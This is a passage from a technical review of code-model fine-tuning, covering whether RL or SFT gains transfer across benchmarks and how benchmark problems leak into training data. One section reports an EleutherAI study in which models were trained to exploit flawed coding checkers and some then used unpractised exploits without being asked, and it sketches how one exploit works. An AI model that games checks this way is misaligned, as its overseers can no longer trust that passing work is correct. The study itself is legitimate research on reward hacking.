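Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about RL. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason at length, on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge questions from fields such as law and medicine. Each copy made one pass through its data with the same algorithm and settings, and there was no SFT version for comparison. The test sets were 16 benchmarks divided among the same three areas.

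| Training field | Gain in that field | Gain in the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| Code | +4.2 | −1.1 |
| Knowledge | −3.1 | +0.5 |

The mathematics and code models improved in their own fields and got slightly worse elsewhere. The knowledge model didn't improve even at knowledge questions, so its results provide little evidence about transfer. In a longer mathematics run, the difference between the gains in mathematics and elsewhere grew from 2 points after 100 steps to 6 after 1,200. Hu and colleagues conclude that RL gains carry over only where the reasoning is similar, as between mathematics and code.

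They also compared 18 public RL-trained models with the models they had started from. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the training field and fell by 3.2 points in other fields. These averages deserve little weight. Eight of the 18 models got worse in their own training field, and the largest gain in a training field came from a model that went from solving 0.5% of MBPP before RL to 76.8% after it. That increase is hard to explain unless most of the starting model's answers had failed because of their format.

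The choice of starting model matters just as much. In an earlier version of the study, Hu and colleagues compared the RL-trained Eurus-2-7B with the Qwen mathematics model it was built on, and found a gain of 46 points outside its training fields. But that gain included the effect of a round of SFT. When they later compared Eurus-2-7B with the SFT version from which RL had started, they found a 4-point loss.

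*Breaking Barriers* and *SWE-RL* disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they classify some benchmarks differently. For a code-trained model, *Breaking Barriers* counts BigCodeBench and HumanEval as in-domain, while *SWE-RL* counts them as out-of-domain. The remaining disagreement is over a few points in mathematics and general knowledge, the only areas both papers count as out-of-domain. The *SWE-RL* model gained 2.8 points on MATH (scored leniently) and 0.3 on MMLU, while the *Breaking Barriers* code model gained 0.5 points on MATH-500 and lost 4.7 on GSM8K.

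The starting models could account for that. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct hadn't specialised in long reasoning, so RL could still train it to reason for longer before answering, which would help with mathematics as much as with code. The DeepSeek model already reasoned at length. Hu and colleagues have some evidence consistent with this. When they repeated the mathematics run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its scores in the other fields rose by 1.4 points instead of falling. But its score on medical exam questions rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its MBPP score fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Such large and uneven changes look more like a change in how the model answers than new skill.

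### Agentic tasks and six outside benchmarks

The clearest positive result for RL comes from a far larger model. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used RL to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 agentic tasks. The model had to change an existing codebase in 1,000 tasks and produce something using a command line in the other 700. The reward was the share of the requested checks that passed, or zero if the model broke any test of existing behaviour. One pass through the tasks raised the model's score on all six benchmarks they tried.

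The table shows how each benchmark differs from the training tasks. A harness is the program that gives an agent its tools and instructions and runs it step by step.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Departure from training | Before | After | 95% interval of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Same format | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Same format, new harness | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
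| DeepSWE | 113 | Larger features | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Jobs lasting hours, new harness | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

The gains range from 4.7 to 20.0 points, and they don't shrink as the benchmarks get further from the training tasks. SWE-Bench Pro, one of the two closest benchmarks, has the smallest gain in points. As a share of headroom, the gain is by far the largest on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (45%) and second largest on SWE-Marathon (21%), the furthest benchmark.

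Half of the intervals include zero, so Mehta and colleagues also ran a pooled test. For each benchmark, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test compares the trained model's successes $a_i$ with the number $E_i$ expected if both models were equally good. It then adds up the differences and divides by their combined standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - E_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i V_i}}$$

Here $V_i$ is the variance of $a_i$ under the same assumption. When only version 4 of Terminal-Bench is counted and version 3 is left out, the trained model had 35.5 more successes than expected, with a standard deviation of 10.5, which gives $z = 3.4$ and a p-value of 0.0007. Almost half of the excess (17.5) comes from SWE-Bench Pro and only 2 from SWE-Marathon. The test is therefore convincing evidence that the model improved overall, but not that it improved at every distance. The p-value is 0.004 for the three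 independent task sets released after the researchers collected the training data.

The "before" scores for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE are public figures from other evaluators. On DeepSWE, using the public figure was the cautious choice because the researchers' own run of the base model scored lower, at 26.5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they did not run the base model themselves, so the measured gain includes the effect of any difference between their set-up and the public one. This weakens the evidence for transfer to a new harness, since the only other benchmark with a new harness is SWE-Marathon, where the model went from solving one of 20 tasks to solving five. Without the two public baselines, the pooled p-value is 0.02.

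All three researchers work at Surge AI, which builds training tasks of this kind and supplied the 1,700 tasks used here, so the company has an interest in the result. They trained one model, with no SFT version for comparison, and ran each benchmark once.

Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to better working habits rather than new knowledge. Most of the base model's failures on DeepSWE were near-misses, and the median failed run passed 86% of its target tests. After training, the model was more careful to meet every stated requirement and to test its work against the specification. This explanation is plausible, but they concentrated on runs where the base model had failed and the trained one had succeeded. Reading the runs with the opposite result as well would show whether the trained model had become more careful or whether some of its successes were due to chance.

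### Contest training and utility tasks

None of those six benchmarks consists of contest problems or short utility tasks. Studies designed to train on contest problems and measure the effect on short utility tasks are hard to find. The closest results are in the detailed scores of broader studies.

Hu and colleagues took some of their code data from contest collections, including APPS. The public models they tested included two versions of DeepCoder, which other developers had trained with RL on contest-style problems. Hu and colleagues started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as DeepCoder's developers, who also trained a 14-billion-parameter version.

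| Benchmark | 1.5B base | Hu and colleagues' code model | DeepCoder 1.5B | 14B base | DeepCoder 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 15.8 | 23.5 | 40.0 | 35.7 |
| Codeforces | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| USACO (olympiad problems) | 5.2 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 34.5 | 23.8 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 53.0 | 70.1 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| MBPP | 47.4 | 54.0 | 58.4 | 89.6 | 88.9 |
| BigCodeBench | 11.2 | 25.3 | 13.0 | 25.9 | 25.9 |

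The smaller DeepCoder shows the expected pattern, gaining 6 points on LiveCodeBench and about 2 on BigCodeBench. The code model of Hu and colleagues shows the reverse, doing no better on contest problems and much worse on HumanEval while more than doubling its BigCodeBench score. The average gain of 4.2 points does not show these differences, and BigCodeBench, with its 1,140 tasks, has a large weight in it.

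It's tempting to read the BigCodeBench result as a big improvement at utility tasks, but the rest of the table argues against it. After training, the small model scored almost the same as a model nine times its size, which was far ahead of it on everything else. More likely, the DeepSeek models often lose marks on BigCodeBench for reasons other than skill, and training happened to fix some of them. A fall to exactly zero on USACO also suggests a single common cause, such as programs that no longer read their input in the right way. Rescoring the saved answers with a more forgiving script would settle it. (The mathematics model, which had trained on no code at all, did better on LiveCodeBench than the code model, at 20.3%.)

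The larger DeepCoder got worse on all three sets of contest problems, which is odd for a model trained on contest problems. Its developers report 57.9% on a version of LiveCodeBench, while Hu and colleagues measured 35.7%. Hu and colleagues stopped every answer at about 16,000 tokens, so a model that has learned to reason for longer than that would be cut off before it finishes.

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on contest-style problems, first with SFT and then with RL. Language models wrote all the problems, solutions and tests. SFT used 200,000 problems, each with a long worked solution from a much stronger model, and RL used another 40,000. These pass@1 scores are for the version based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, calculated from eight programs per problem.

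| Test | Base | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 17.5 | 60.3 | 62.9 |
| Codeforces | 6.6 | 38.4 | 38.1 |
| MBPP+ (MBPP with stricter tests) | 62.7 | 72.7 | 71.8 |

SFT raised the score by 32 points on Codeforces and 10 on MBPP+. These gains are much closer as shares of headroom, at 34% and 27%. So SFT on contest problems can improve a model on simpler tasks of a different style. RL then added almost nothing on either set. In the 14-billion-parameter version, it raised the Codeforces score by 2.7 points and lowered the MBPP+ score by 0.4.

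However, MBPP+ is a poor substitute for utility tasks because its short functions rarely need libraries. The worked solutions to the contest problems also taught the model to reason at length, so long solutions to other kinds of problems might have produced the same gain. Ren and colleagues, for example, raised a model's LiveCodeBench score by 18 points with SFT on mathematics.

Some evidence suggests transfer in the opposite direction. *DRIVE* (2025) reports that adding general coding problems and reasoning-heavy problems to the SFT data significantly improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's performance on contest problems.

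### Held-out ways of cheating

The same design can measure what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models to cheat on coding tests and checked whether they would also cheat in ways they hadn't practised. It built about 750 coding problems with flawed checkers, which a program can fool in 26 different ways. The easiest is to include a particular comment. In a harder one, the checker works out the expected answer from the same inputs it gave to the program, so the program can swap those inputs for ones with a known answer.

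The researchers fine-tuned four models with SFT on 371 examples covering 13 of these exploits. They then tested the models twice on the other 13, once with and once without asking them to look for exploits.

| Model | Held-out exploits used when asked | When not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |

GPT-OSS and Qwen were equally good at finding new exploits, but only GPT-OSS often used them without being told to. An evaluator who tested only whether the models could find exploits would have rated them equal, while testing only unprompted use might have led to the conclusion that Qwen had learned nothing transferable.

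The problem descriptions contain hints about each exploit, which probably makes cheating more common than it would be in ordinary work. Fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, so not all of the 35% reflects new ability. The group had first tried RL on Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In this study, SFT changed behaviour beyond the training examples, at least in GPT-OSS.

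The distinction between what a model can do and what it does by default also matters for ordinary coding skills. A contest-trained model may be able to use pandas but still write its own loops because it was trained to do so. Running the utility tasks both with and without an instruction to use the relevant library would help distinguish a model that can't use the library from one that doesn't use it by default.

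### Whether data, compute or recall explains the gap

In *SWE-RL* and the Generalization Spectrum, researchers trained the same model separately with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). RL did at least as well as SFT on nearly every test, whether the test was close to the training data or far from it. The RL-only studies show that this advantage doesn't guarantee transfer. RL raised scores on all six of Surge AI's benchmarks, but it lowered several scores in *Breaking Barriers*, including some on the same kind of problem used for training.

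Differences in data could explain much of the gap. In *SWE-RL*, the SFT model was also trained on general coding and conversation data that the RL model's training did not include. Zhang and colleagues' SFT model trained on the same 64 reference solutions hundreds of times and learned little that carried over, while *X-Coder* used 200,000 different problems and improved every score in its table. Wu and colleagues also found that, for the same number of examples, more problems with one solution each worked better than fewer problems with several. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues more generally that plain SFT can match or beat RL with suitable data.

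Compute is harder to compare. The *SWE-RL* model made about 820,000 attempts during training (1,600 steps with 512 attempts each), while SFT on a fixed set of examples doesn't require the model to generate any. But preparing the data for SFT can also take a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues had other models write 1.6 million solutions to get 200,000 verified ones.

Recall of training problems could also matter, and only Zhang and colleagues controlled for it. In *SWE-RL*, the SFT model scored 5 points lower than the RL model on repairs. The SFT model may have learned less from its training, or it may have memorised more of the training problems and generalised less, and the published scores are consistent with both explanations.

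A fair test for utility tasks would train one base model on the same contest problems in three ways: with RL, with SFT on its own correct solutions, and with SFT on a stronger model's solutions. It would then compare the resulting models at equal recall on the full BigCodeBench, with several training runs per method. If SFT on the model's own solutions came close to RL on BigCodeBench, as it did on Zhang and colleagues' unrelated contest problems, the source of the solutions would matter more than the choice between SFT and RL.

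## How held-out problems get into training data

Comparing contest problems with utility tasks depends on the utility tasks being absent from the fine-tuning data. These tasks also circulate as copies, posted solutions and rewrites, so deleting the benchmark's own file isn't enough to remove them.

### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate contains the test problem word for word, apart from formatting. If someone copies a benchmark's repository and a crawler picks up the copy, every problem in it is an exact duplicate.

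A near duplicate is a copy of text or code with small edits. For example, one test function in Python-150, a dataset of documented functions, rounds a number if it lies within `epsilon` of an integer. A version that renames `epsilon` to `tolerance` would be a near duplicate.

A semantic duplicate may look completely different from the original problem. Spiesberger and colleagues found one for an MBPP problem that asks for a function to flatten a nested list into a single list. The reference solution uses a loop and a stack. The duplicate, which comes from the published training data of the language model Olmo 3, is a function that calls itself on each inner list. The description, variable names and structure all differ, but a model that has learned to write this function can solve the MBPP problem.

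Under this definition, a harder training problem counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, but an easier one doesn't count.

Similar wording is a poor guide to whether a held-out problem has appeared in the training data. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) compares "return true if string is float" with "return true if string is verb", which differ by one word but need entirely different programs.

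### Copies of the benchmark

QuixBugs is a set of 40 short programs, each with a bug on a single line. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 software-engineering benchmarks with the pretraining data of StarCoder, an open code model trained on public GitHub repositories. It found that all 40 QuixBugs programs were in the data because a GitHub user's copy of the whole benchmark had been included.

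Writing the HumanEval problems by hand kept them out of training data only until people began to copy the benchmark. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for each HumanEval prompt and found at least 43 hits for every one, with a median of 99.

They also describe a less visible route, in which evaluators send benchmark problems to a commercial model through its provider's interface and the provider may later train on some of that traffic. As evidence, they gave one commercial system HumanEval prompts with part of the instruction missing, and it still produced the benchmark's exact solution. This shows that the system had memorised the solution, but it could just as well have learned it from GitHub.

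### Solution repositories and tutorials

People who practise for contests and job interviews often post their solutions. Zhou and colleagues found 108 leaked APPS problems in StarCoder's data and traced the copies to sources including 36 repositories with "leetcode" in their names. (They give the leakage rate as 10.8%, but 108 of the 10,000 problems they list is 1.1%.) Other leaked items came from repositories with names like "competitive-programming" and "Data-Structures-Algorithms-Handbook".

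Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers exclude repositories with such names from pretraining data. This takes little effort, but it would also remove a lot of useful teaching material and miss solutions stored under less obvious names. A repository may also contain a solution without the problem statement, so searching only for the statement won't find it.

### Collections with the same sources

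Many public collections of contest problems overlap because their makers scraped the same websites or built on one another's work. *CPRet* (Deng, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes and dates below, and *CodeElo* (2025) and Li and colleagues give the sources.

| Collection | Problems | Sources | Collected up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 10,000 | Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis, Codeforces | October 2020 |
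| CodeContests | 13,600 | Two earlier collections, plus Codeforces | July 2021 |
| TACO | 26,400 | APPS, CodeContests and other contest sites | February 2023 |

A developer who fine-tunes a model on TACO and tests it on APPS may be testing it on problems it has already seen. LiveCodeBench has a similar weakness because Jain and colleagues take its problems from some of the same sites as TACO and APPS. Selecting problems by release date protects against leakage only if the cutoff date accounts for the fine-tuning data as well as the pretraining data. A model whose pretraining data ends in 2024 may still have learned 2025 problems from a recent fine-tuning set.

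A single collection can also contain the same problem twice. *CodeNet* (2021), a collection of about 4,000 programming problems with solutions, includes the results of a clustering analysis that was used to find identical problems. Without such a check, a random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set.

### The same problem on several sites

Contest organisers sometimes reuse an old problem, often without knowing it. Contestants tend to notice and complain, so Deng and colleagues collected discussion threads from Codeforces and Luogu, a Chinese programming site. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these to about 5,000 posts, and experienced competitive programmers confirmed about 700 pairs of duplicate problems.

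They sorted the pairs into three grades. In an "exact match", an accepted solution to one problem also passes the other unchanged. In a "near match", the solution needs minor edits to pass. In a "method match", the two problems share only the main idea and approach. The grades depend on the solutions rather than the wording, so an "exact match" can have two completely different stories, like the maze and the trolley in the Generalization Spectrum. Such a pair would be semantic duplicates by the definitions above.

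The number of discussions mentioning duplicate problems rose from 3 in the first year counted to 285 in the last. Some of that growth may reflect a community that grew and posted more, but the count also misses every duplicate that nobody mentioned. A split by date can't catch these duplicates, because a problem published after a model's cutoff date may duplicate one that is ten years old.

### Problems written by a model

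Developers increasingly use language models to write training problems. These models may have been trained on the benchmark themselves and may reproduce parts of it, even if the prompt contains no benchmark problems.

Matton and colleagues examined evol-instruct, a popular set of 110,000 synthetic coding prompts, and found many that were equivalent to HumanEval problems. They suggest either that benchmark problems leaked into the process that generated the prompts, or that there are so few sensible short exercises that a set this large covers most of them anyway. The distinction hardly matters for a HumanEval score, because the model has been trained on equivalent problems either way.

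Contest problems are longer and more varied, so a training set should cover fewer of them by accident. The *X-Coder* models were trained on 240,000 contest-style problems, all written by language models, and a set that large could still contain many reworded versions of old contest problems.

### Solutions from a contaminated teacher

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. If the teacher has trained on a benchmark, the student's score on that benchmark can rise even if none of its problems appear in the student's training data.

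Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) showed in *Data Laundering* that a student model can pick up test answers from its teacher without training on the test questions itself. They trained a teacher on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, then trained a tiny two-layer student to match the teacher's output scores on medical exam questions. The student scored 73.9% on GPQA. When trained on medical questions without the teacher, it scored 25.8%, about the same as guessing. The researchers warn that test answers can leak this way by accident, because developers often don't know what a teacher was trained on.

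That experiment gave the student the teacher's numerical scores, but developers who use a commercial teacher usually get only text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) also trained students on the teacher's text answers to general instructions unrelated to GPQA. Four Qwen and Gemma students gained 3 to 7 points on GPQA. When they repeated the experiment for the smallest Qwen student with a teacher that hadn't been trained on the benchmark, the gain disappeared.

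This is much weaker evidence than the first result. The smallest student gained 5 points, or ten questions out of 198, which could be chance, although all four students improved. Neither study tested code, so it's unclear how much a contaminated teacher would matter for contest solutions.

### Problem sets for reinforcement learning

RL training requires problems that can be checked automatically. Benchmarks consist of such problems, so a developer who merges public collections into an RL training set can easily include a test set by mistake.

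Olmo 3's RL data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles that the Olmo team also used to evaluate the model. The team has since fixed the error. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the error only because the data was public, so it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is more contaminated than models whose training data is secret.

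### How common duplicates are

Zhou and colleagues used MinHash, a fast method for estimating how much two texts overlap, to narrow 1.7 trillion pairs of benchmark items and training files to about 6,700 possible duplicates. Two people then labelled each of these pairs and confirmed 1,950 as duplicates. On average, 4.8% of a Python benchmark had leaked, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. More than half of the Python average comes from one benchmark, QuixBugs.

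These averages are probably too low, because the method compares each benchmark item with a whole file. If someone pastes a 20-line solution into a 200-line file, they overlap by only about a tenth, far below the 70% needed to flag the pair. The search found only 3 of the 164 HumanEval problems. Matton and colleagues cite an earlier study that used code plagiarism detectors and found 18.9% of HumanEval in The Stack. StarCoder's data came from only part of that collection, which may explain some of the difference.

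Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates of test problems in a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of the data used to fine-tune its instruction-following version, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. The researchers then used a Gemini model to check each test problem against its 100 closest matches in each training dataset, and a stronger Gemini model to recheck the flagged pairs.

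Researchers searched 1% of the pretraining data and found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of 468 CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. They describe these figures as lower bounds because they left out the rest of the data and checked only the closest matches. In a hand-labelled sample, the judge they used to identify duplicates also missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

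But false matches could make the CodeForces figure too high, because a single one is enough to count a problem as duplicated. With 100 independent candidates per problem, a judge that wrongly flagged 1.4% of them would produce a figure of 76% even with no real duplicates. The hand-labelled sample shows only that the first judge's rate of false matches was at most 5.5%, although the second judge should have removed some of them. For CodeForces, a training problem could also count as a duplicate if it only supplied the key insight, which is a looser standard than the researchers' own definition.

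The share of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate is a more reliable figure, because the judge has far fewer chances to make a mistake. That share was 28% for CodeForces and 90% for MBPP, so the finding for MBPP is well supported, but the true figure for CodeForces is much less certain.

Zhou and colleagues found 4 leaked problems out of 974 (0.4%) in MBPP, while Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates of all the MBPP problems they tested. The studies used different training data, but their results probably differ mainly because the teams were looking for different things. Copies of MBPP's text may be rare in StarCoder's data even if functions that do the same tasks, such as flattening a list, are common.

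### Why utility tasks are especially exposed

Programmers write the same short utility functions again and again. A developer can remove every copy of a benchmark that asks for a list-flattening function and still train on hundreds of such functions. The model has then trained on the task even though the benchmark file was held out.

Spiesberger and colleagues estimate from the MBPP results that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test problem. At that rate, a fine-tuning set with two million examples, about the size of Olmo 3's SFT data, would contain around 800 duplicates of each test problem, and standard filters remove very few of them.

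BigCodeBench should be less exposed than MBPP because its tasks combine several library calls. Few people will have independently written a function that shuffles every permutation of a list and averages the differences between neighbours. But tasks like reading a CSV file and plotting one of its columns likely have many duplicates. Zhou and colleagues found no leaked BigCodeBench tasks, but this is only weak evidence that the benchmark is clean. They searched StarCoder's data, which ends in 2022, two years before BigCodeBench came out, so it couldn't have contained copies of the benchmark. Their method was also poorly suited to finding independently written versions.

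Some researchers don't see this as a problem. They think developers should bring all common tasks into the training data, a view that Spiesberger and colleagues discuss as an objection to their own work. Training on common tasks is a sensible way to build a product. If people want a model to clean up spreadsheets, developers should train it on spreadsheets, and users won't care whether it generalised or memorised.

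When utility tasks have duplicates in the fine-tuning data, the utility score measures how well the model does familiar work, so a gain no longer shows that contest training has transferred. Evaluators can measure both usefulness and transfer by separating the tasks with duplicates from those without. The score on all the tasks shows how useful the model is for common jobs, and only the gain on tasks without duplicates counts as transfer.

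### Leakage before and during fine-tuning

Duplicates in the pretraining data raise a model's score both before and after fine-tuning, so their effect mostly cancels when the gain is calculated. A utility task with a thousand such duplicates can therefore still be a fair test of what contest training adds, as long as the base model doesn't already solve it every time. A duplicate in the fine-tuning data distorts the gain more, because it raises only the score after training.

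Fine-tuning data is easier to check than pretraining data because it is much smaller and the developer has it. The contest problems are unlikely to contain many utility tasks. The general coding data that developers often mix in to keep a model versatile is a greater risk. Wei and colleagues mixed in such data for the SFT model in *SWE-RL*.

Leakage from pretraining is a bigger problem when evaluators compare fine-tuning methods, because some methods preserve more of what the base model has memorised. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared CodeSearchNet, a common pretraining dataset, with five datasets used for fine-tuning and testing, looking for functions that shared most of their names and constants. CodeSearchNet contained duplicates of 22.8% of a code-translation dataset, 15.0% of Python-150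 and 13.8% of TL-CodeSum, a set of Java methods with descriptions. The share was below 5% for each of the other two.

They then pretrained small models from scratch on about 129,000 functions, with or without the overlapping ones, and fine-tuned both versions in the same way. After full fine-tuning, the models that had seen the overlapping functions were significantly better on those test items in only two of four tasks. These models were significantly better in all four tasks with LoRA and with prefix tuning, which trains a few added vectors and leaves the original weights unchanged.

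LoRA can look better than full fine-tuning on a leaked test set only because the model forgets less of the leaked data. The same effect might explain part of LoRA's advantage in the masking experiments of Hajipour and colleagues, whose models had already seen similar code during pretraining.

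## What leaked problems do to the scores

Leaked contest problems and leaked utility tasks distort the comparison in opposite directions. Suppose fine-tuning adds 8 points on new contest problems and 3 on new utility tasks, and having trained on a problem adds another 20 points in either set.

| What leaks into the fine-tuning data (invented figures) | Contest gain | Utility gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
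| Nothing | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 30% of the contest problems | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| 30% of the utility tasks | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| 30% of both | 14 | 9 | 5 |

The model is equally good at new problems in all four rows. When contest problems leak, the difference between the two gains more than doubles, and the model looks as if it had mostly memorised. When utility tasks leak, the difference disappears, and recall looks like generalisation. When both leak equally, the difference is correct, but both gains are 6 points too high.

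Even a modest leak into the utility tasks can mislead. With these figures, a model with no transfer would show a 3-point utility gain if 15% of the tasks had leaked. Developers will probably investigate a model that looks too narrow, but they have less reason to check one that seems to generalise well.

The 20 points are an assumption. Researchers have tried to measure the real figure by removing leaked examples from a training set and training again, or by adding duplicates on purpose.

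### Removing leaked examples

Around 2024, developers often fine-tuned code models on exercises and solutions written by GPT models. Wang, He and colleagues noticed in *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?* (2024) that models trained on some of these datasets had excellent scores on HumanEval but unimpressive ones on LiveCodeBench. They measured how much the text of each HumanEval problem overlapped with its closest match in the training data, and removed leaked examples from three datasets until the average overlap was about 5%. They then compared Llama 3 8B models fine-tuned on each dataset with and without those examples.

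| Dataset | Overlap before cleaning | Examples removed | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codefuse-Evol-Instruct | 8.9% | 0.7% | 61.0 → 59.1 (−1.9) | 13.5 → 12.3 (−1.3) |
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct | 43.2% | 2.8% | 68.3 → 65.9 (−2.4) | 15.3 → 13.0 (−2.3) |
| Code-Feedback | 30.5% | 3.4% | 64.0 → 56.7 (−7.3) | 13.8 → 14.8 (+1.0) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that cleaning lowers HumanEval scores significantly and leaves LiveCodeBench scores almost unchanged, as one would expect if the removed examples had helped only through recall. Code-Feedback fits this pattern well. Magicoder doesn't, because its two scores fell by almost the same amount. Its scores on HumanEval's stricter version and on the easy LiveCodeBench problems both fell by 4.2 points. The model lost a much larger share of the problems it had been solving on LiveCodeBench (15%) than on HumanEval (4%).

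So the Magicoder result is not evidence that the removed examples helped specifically through recall. They may have been good training examples that helped with both benchmarks, or the second training run may have gone slightly worse. The size of the drop also didn't match the amount of overlap. Magicoder had the most overlap with HumanEval, but its drop there was a third the size of Code-Feedback's.

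Chance could account for most of the table. The percentages fit a LiveCodeBench set of 400 problems, which would mean Magicoder's score fell by nine problems there and by four on HumanEval. Only Code-Feedback's drop of 12 problems on HumanEval stands out, at about two standard errors, and that ignores variation between training runs. Codefuse is the closest to a control because it had little overlap and lost only 458 of its 66,862 examples, yet both of its scores still fell. A better control would be to remove the same number of examples at random from each dataset, repeat this several times, and measure how much the scores change.

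Wang and colleagues found many training examples almost identical to HumanEval problems, so the leak was almost certainly real. Their experiment doesn't establish how many points the leak added to the scores, except perhaps for one dataset.

Wang and colleagues suspect that cleaning also missed some leaked HumanEval problems in the Magicoder data. The cleaned data still gave the best HumanEval score of the three datasets (65.9%) but the worst BigCodeBench score (21.8%, against 25.4% for Codefuse and 27.0% for Code-Feedback). Training on many short, self-contained functions would produce the same pattern without any leak.

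### Adding duplicates on purpose

Experimenters have much more control when they add the duplicates themselves, because a random split decides which problems the model sees. Spiesberger and colleagues divided a benchmark in half and used LoRA to fine-tune Olmo 3 Instruct (7 billion parameters) on duplicates of one half. They then tested the model on the original problems from both halves and on a related control benchmark, sampling eight answers per problem.

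Claude Opus 4.5 made semantic duplicates of the MBPP problems by rewording each problem five times and writing five new solutions. Each new solution had to pass the original tests and differ enough from the earlier ones. HumanEval was the control.

| Fine-tuning data | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 (+16.6) | 48.8 (+2.4) | 49.2 (−6.1) |
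| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 (+8.7) | 53.6 (+7.2) | 67.0 (+11.7) |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 48.8 (+2.4) | 53.1 (−2.2) |

Training on exact duplicates has the effect usually expected of contamination. The model does much better on the problems it has trained on, hardly better on the rest of the benchmark, and perhaps worse on HumanEval. The 14-point difference between the two halves of the benchmark directly measures the item-specific gain, so the 20 points in the invented example seem reasonable for exact copies.

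With semantic duplicates, the seen half improved by only 1.5 points more than the unseen half, so the item-specific gain nearly disappears. An evaluator who looked for leakage by comparing seen and unseen problems would find almost none, even though the model had trained on five rewritten versions of every seen problem. A small item-specific gain is therefore weak evidence that a training set is clean.

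The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The gains on the seen half are calculated by assuming that the untrained model would have scored 46.4% there too, because the table gives its score only for the unseen half. A random split should make the halves similar but not identical. The 11.7-point rise on HumanEval is about three standard errors, which is hard to explain by the choice of problems.

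Spiesberger and colleagues call that rise surprising, and its cause is unclear. The similarity between MBPP and HumanEval, both collections of short Python exercises, doesn't explain it on its own, because exact duplicates gave practice on the same problems without improving HumanEval scores. One difference is that the model that improved saw five wordings and five solutions per problem, which left less room for memorising a single text. Opus 4.5 also wrote those solutions with a comment above every line, whereas MBPP's own solutions are mostly bare code by crowd workers. If the exact duplicates kept that code, the two models imitated solutions from different sources. Zhang and colleagues found in their experiments that the source of the solutions made a large difference to how far a model's learning generalised.

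A useful extra condition would keep the MBPP problems unchanged and replace only the solutions with the five from Opus. If the HumanEval score rose by ten points again, the better solutions would explain the rise, and the rewording wouldn't matter.

### Shallow generalisation

On MuSR, a different kind of benchmark, the gain spread to the unseen half but no further. Its murder mysteries are long stories generated from a tree of facts about two suspects, and the model has to name the murderer. Spiesberger and colleagues made three grades of semantic duplicate. The closest was a new story from the same tree, the next changed one branch that didn't affect the answer, and the loosest changed all the facts about the innocent suspect.

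The model scored 66.0% before fine-tuning. Afterwards, every version scored between 85% and 88% on both halves, whether it had trained on exact duplicates or on any of the three grades. Scores on the control, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective, stayed between 27% and 30%. Fine-tuning on texts that merely resembled MuSR problems changed the MuSR score by less than 3 points.

Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation. Training on duplicates of some of a benchmark's problems raises the score on its other problems, but not on related benchmarks. Of the three parts of the gain, the item-specific and transfer parts are close to zero, and the distribution-specific part is about 20 points.

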